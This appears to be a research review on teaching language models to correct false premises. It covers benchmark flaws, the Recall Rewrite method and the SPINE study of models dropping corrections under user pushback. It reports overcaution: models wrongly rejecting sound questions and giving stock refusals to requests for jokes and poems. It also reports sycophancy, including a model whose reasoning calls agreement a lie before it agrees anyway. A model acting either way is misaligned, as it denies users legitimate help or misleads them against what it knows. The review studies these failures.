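The two kinds of sound question also test different things. After training on 256 pairs, MACAW wrongly rejected 24% of ordinary questions and 23% of twins. Adding ordinary questions to the training data lowered the rate to 2% on ordinary questions, but only to 16% on twins. The model seems to have learned mainly that questions like those in ARC-DA are safe, and much less about how to check a premise. The ordinary questions in the test also came from ARC-DA, so the rate might be higher for ordinary questions from other sources.

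The share of a model's rejections that are justified depends heavily on how often it wrongly rejects sound questions. Suppose 13% of questions have a false premise, as in Wang and colleagues' sample of chatbot logs, and the model catches 85.6% of them. If it wrongly rejects 1.4% of sound questions, about 90% of its rejections will be justified. If it wrongly rejects 12%, only about half will be. Honesty data for real users would therefore benefit from sound questions of both kinds, and developers should report the error rate on each.

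### Benchmarks that give every target the same score

A developer who trains a model to correct false premises also needs a test that distinguishes those corrections from "I don't know". Two relevant benchmarks, UnknownBench and AbstentionBench, mostly do not make this distinction.

In UnknownBench, Liu and colleagues count false-premise questions as outside a model's knowledge, even if the model knows that the premise is false.

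Their description of the ideal reply has a related problem. They expect a model to point out the false premise but also to express high uncertainty, even though a model that knows who founded Google should be confident when it corrects the premise. Liu and colleagues ask each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. For the Zuckerberg question, a model could honestly answer 10 if it is rating its correction, or 0 if it is rating any date it might give.

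*AbstentionBench* counts a reply as an abstention if it avoids answering directly, whether by admitting ignorance, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what makes the question unanswerable. A language model classifies each reply as an abstention or not, based on the question and the reply. It was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had also labeled.

The first three targets should therefore count as abstentions. The fourth is harder to predict because it rejects the question but also gives a date. A judge that must choose between "yes" and "no" might treat "2004" as a direct answer and mark the most informative reply as a failure.

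Scoring corrections and "I don't know" replies alike makes sense for a broad benchmark, since false premises are only one of six scenarios in *AbstentionBench* and some of the others have nothing to correct. But the score can hide a loss of honesty. Suppose a model corrects 80% of false premises, and fine-tuning on standard honesty data makes it say "I don't know" to those same questions. Its score would stay at 80%, even though users would no longer learn about their mistakes.

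Using recall as the main score is a further limitation. The researchers chose it because the models they tested rarely abstained when they should have answered, but that may not be true of a model trained to challenge premises. In Hu and colleagues' tests, one version of GPT-3 that had seen no examples labeled 98.5% of false-premise questions as tricky. Judged by recall alone, this would look like an excellent result, but the model's accuracy was only 53.2%, which means it also labeled about 92% of the true-premise twins as tricky.

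A more informative test would record refusals, admissions of ignorance and corrections separately, check whether each correction is accurate, and report how often the model challenges a true premise.

*AbstentionBench* tested successive versions of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Abstention generally improved during fine-tuning and preference training, then got worse after reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. Two reasoning models also abstained less than the models they were built from, by 24% on average. These are older models, and the results do not measure corrections separately. Still, a developer who teaches corrections during fine-tuning should test for them again at the end of training, since later stages that reward definite answers might undo what the model learned.

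### Training on what the model can recall

*Stick to What You Know* tests a different approach, which is to rewrite ordinary training replies so that they contain only facts the model already knows. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, works in four steps:

1. A stronger model splits each reference reply into separate claims and writes five questions about each factual claim.
2. The model that will be trained answers each question twice.
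3. A claim counts as known if at least two of its questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. The stronger model removes the unknown claims from the reply. If too little remains, the target becomes "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

The researchers applied this to 3,467 examples for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known, and 302 of the replies became refusals. They then tested the trained model on UnknownBench and compared it with a model trained on the original replies. In the table, precision is the share of refusals given to unanswerable questions. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

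| Part of UnknownBench | Training | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | Standard | 56.6% | 83.1% | 12% |
| False premises | Recall Rewrite | 64.1% | 74.0% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | Standard | 43.9% | 79.0% | 12% |
| Invented concepts | Recall Rewrite | 66.3% | 71.4% | 27% |
| Search queries with an invented noun | Standard | 50.7% | 67.7% | 24% |
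| Search queries with an invented noun | Recall Rewrite | 79.1% | 62.6% | 47% |

Of the methods compared, Recall Rewrite had the highest F1 score on all three parts, and the researchers conclude that it improves refusal behavior. That conclusion seems fair for invented concepts, where the model refused many more unanswerable questions and overall accuracy rose from 66.1% to 69.9%.

The result for false premises is much weaker. The model's refusal rate rose by 7.5 percentage points on false-premise questions, but by about 11 points on their true-premise counterparts. Accuracy fell from 72.6% to 70.8%, so the model became more cautious without getting better at distinguishing the two kinds of question. F1 still rose slightly, from 67.4 to 68.7, because it gives no credit for correctly answering a true-premise question.

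An and colleagues found a similar pattern when they cleaned honesty labels, with a large gain on invented entities for one of their models and little change on FalseQA. Both results make sense if these methods mainly teach a model to notice missing information. The model has nothing to recall about an invented sport, but it has plenty stored about tigers and eggs. To handle the question about tigers and eggs well, it has to use what it knows to reject the premise, which neither method trains it to do.

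The trained model also used the fixed refusal sentence on requests that had nothing to do with missing facts. On an instruction-following test, it began its reply with the refusal on 30 of 541 prompts, most of which asked for creative writing such as jokes and poems. The training set contained some misplaced refusals, including one for "Tell me a funny joke!" A stock reply is easy to learn and apparently easy to overuse. A correction might be less prone to overuse because it has to mention the particular mistake, though FalseQA's results show that a model can also learn to object where it shouldn't.

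Recall Rewrite could be more useful for writing corrections than for replacing them. Suppose the reference correction is that Zuckerberg did not start Google, and that Page and Brin founded it in 1998. The method could test each claim and remove only the date if the model recalled everything else. If the model recalled none of the claims, the training target could be a statement that the model can't confirm the premise, instead of the stock refusal. The researchers did not try this, and the method would need some changes. They found that many of its questions about claims were badly targeted, so a claim could count as unknown because of how the question was worded.

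### Keeping a correction when the user disagrees

A model can correct a false premise and then retract the correction. Users who believe that Zuckerberg started Google may well argue, and models tend toward sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 false-premise questions from CREPE. A language model played a user who was sure of the false premise and never gave in. After each reply, it chose from 24 argumentative tactics and wrote a new one-sentence challenge. The conversation ended after 25 turns or when the model under test stated the false premise as a general truth, which the paper calls a collapse. Hedged or partial concessions did not count as collapses.

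| Model | No correction in first reply | Collapsed within 5 turns | Collapsed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |

The collapse rates include questions whose premises the model failed to correct in its first reply, but these were too few to matter much. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 98 of the 100 premises at first and later abandoned 63 of those corrections. An initial correction is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model will keep to it.

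Few real users would argue for 24 turns in a row, so the rates at 25 turns describe an extreme case. The rates also depend on how skillful the pressure is. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 50% of the questions within five turns under the full method, but on only 20% when the user's challenges came from fixed scripts. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was another source of error. It was also one of the models under test, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of its verdicts on a sample from the false-premise conversations.

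Tang and colleagues also examined the written reasoning of models that make it available. The correct fact still appeared in the reasoning on the turn where the model gave in for 83% of DeepSeek's collapses, 83% of Gemini's and 50% of Claude's. The Gemini and Claude figures count only turns on which those models produced reasoning. In one conversation, the user insisted that stoplights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek first explained that the sensors detect metal, but it agreed with the user on turn 12. In its reasoning on that turn, it called agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply didn't include one.

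As with the reasoning models that supported false claims on demand, missing knowledge does not easily explain these collapses. A label marking the model as able to refute the premise would still be correct after the model had given in.

The same four models collapsed less often when the user insisted on a stereotype, at rates of 20% to 62% after 25 turns. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but have no equivalent training for maintaining a factual correction. This is plausible, but stereotypes differ from mistakes about stoplights in other ways, and the study did not test the effect of training.

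If the explanation is right, honesty training data should include conversations in which the user disputes a correction and the model politely keeps to it. Some of these disputes should be emotional, because across both kinds of conversation, models weakened their position on 44.3% of turns that used an emotional appeal, compared with 21.6% for plain disagreement. The simulated user chose when to use each tactic, so timing may explain part of the difference.

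Conversations that train a model to stand by its corrections would also need matching examples in which it withdraws a mistaken challenge after the user gives good evidence. A model will sometimes challenge a true premise, and if it were trained only to stand firm, it would defend that mistake as firmly as a sound correction. The training should include both kinds of conversation so that the model learns to respond to the evidence and not to the number of times the user repeats a claim.
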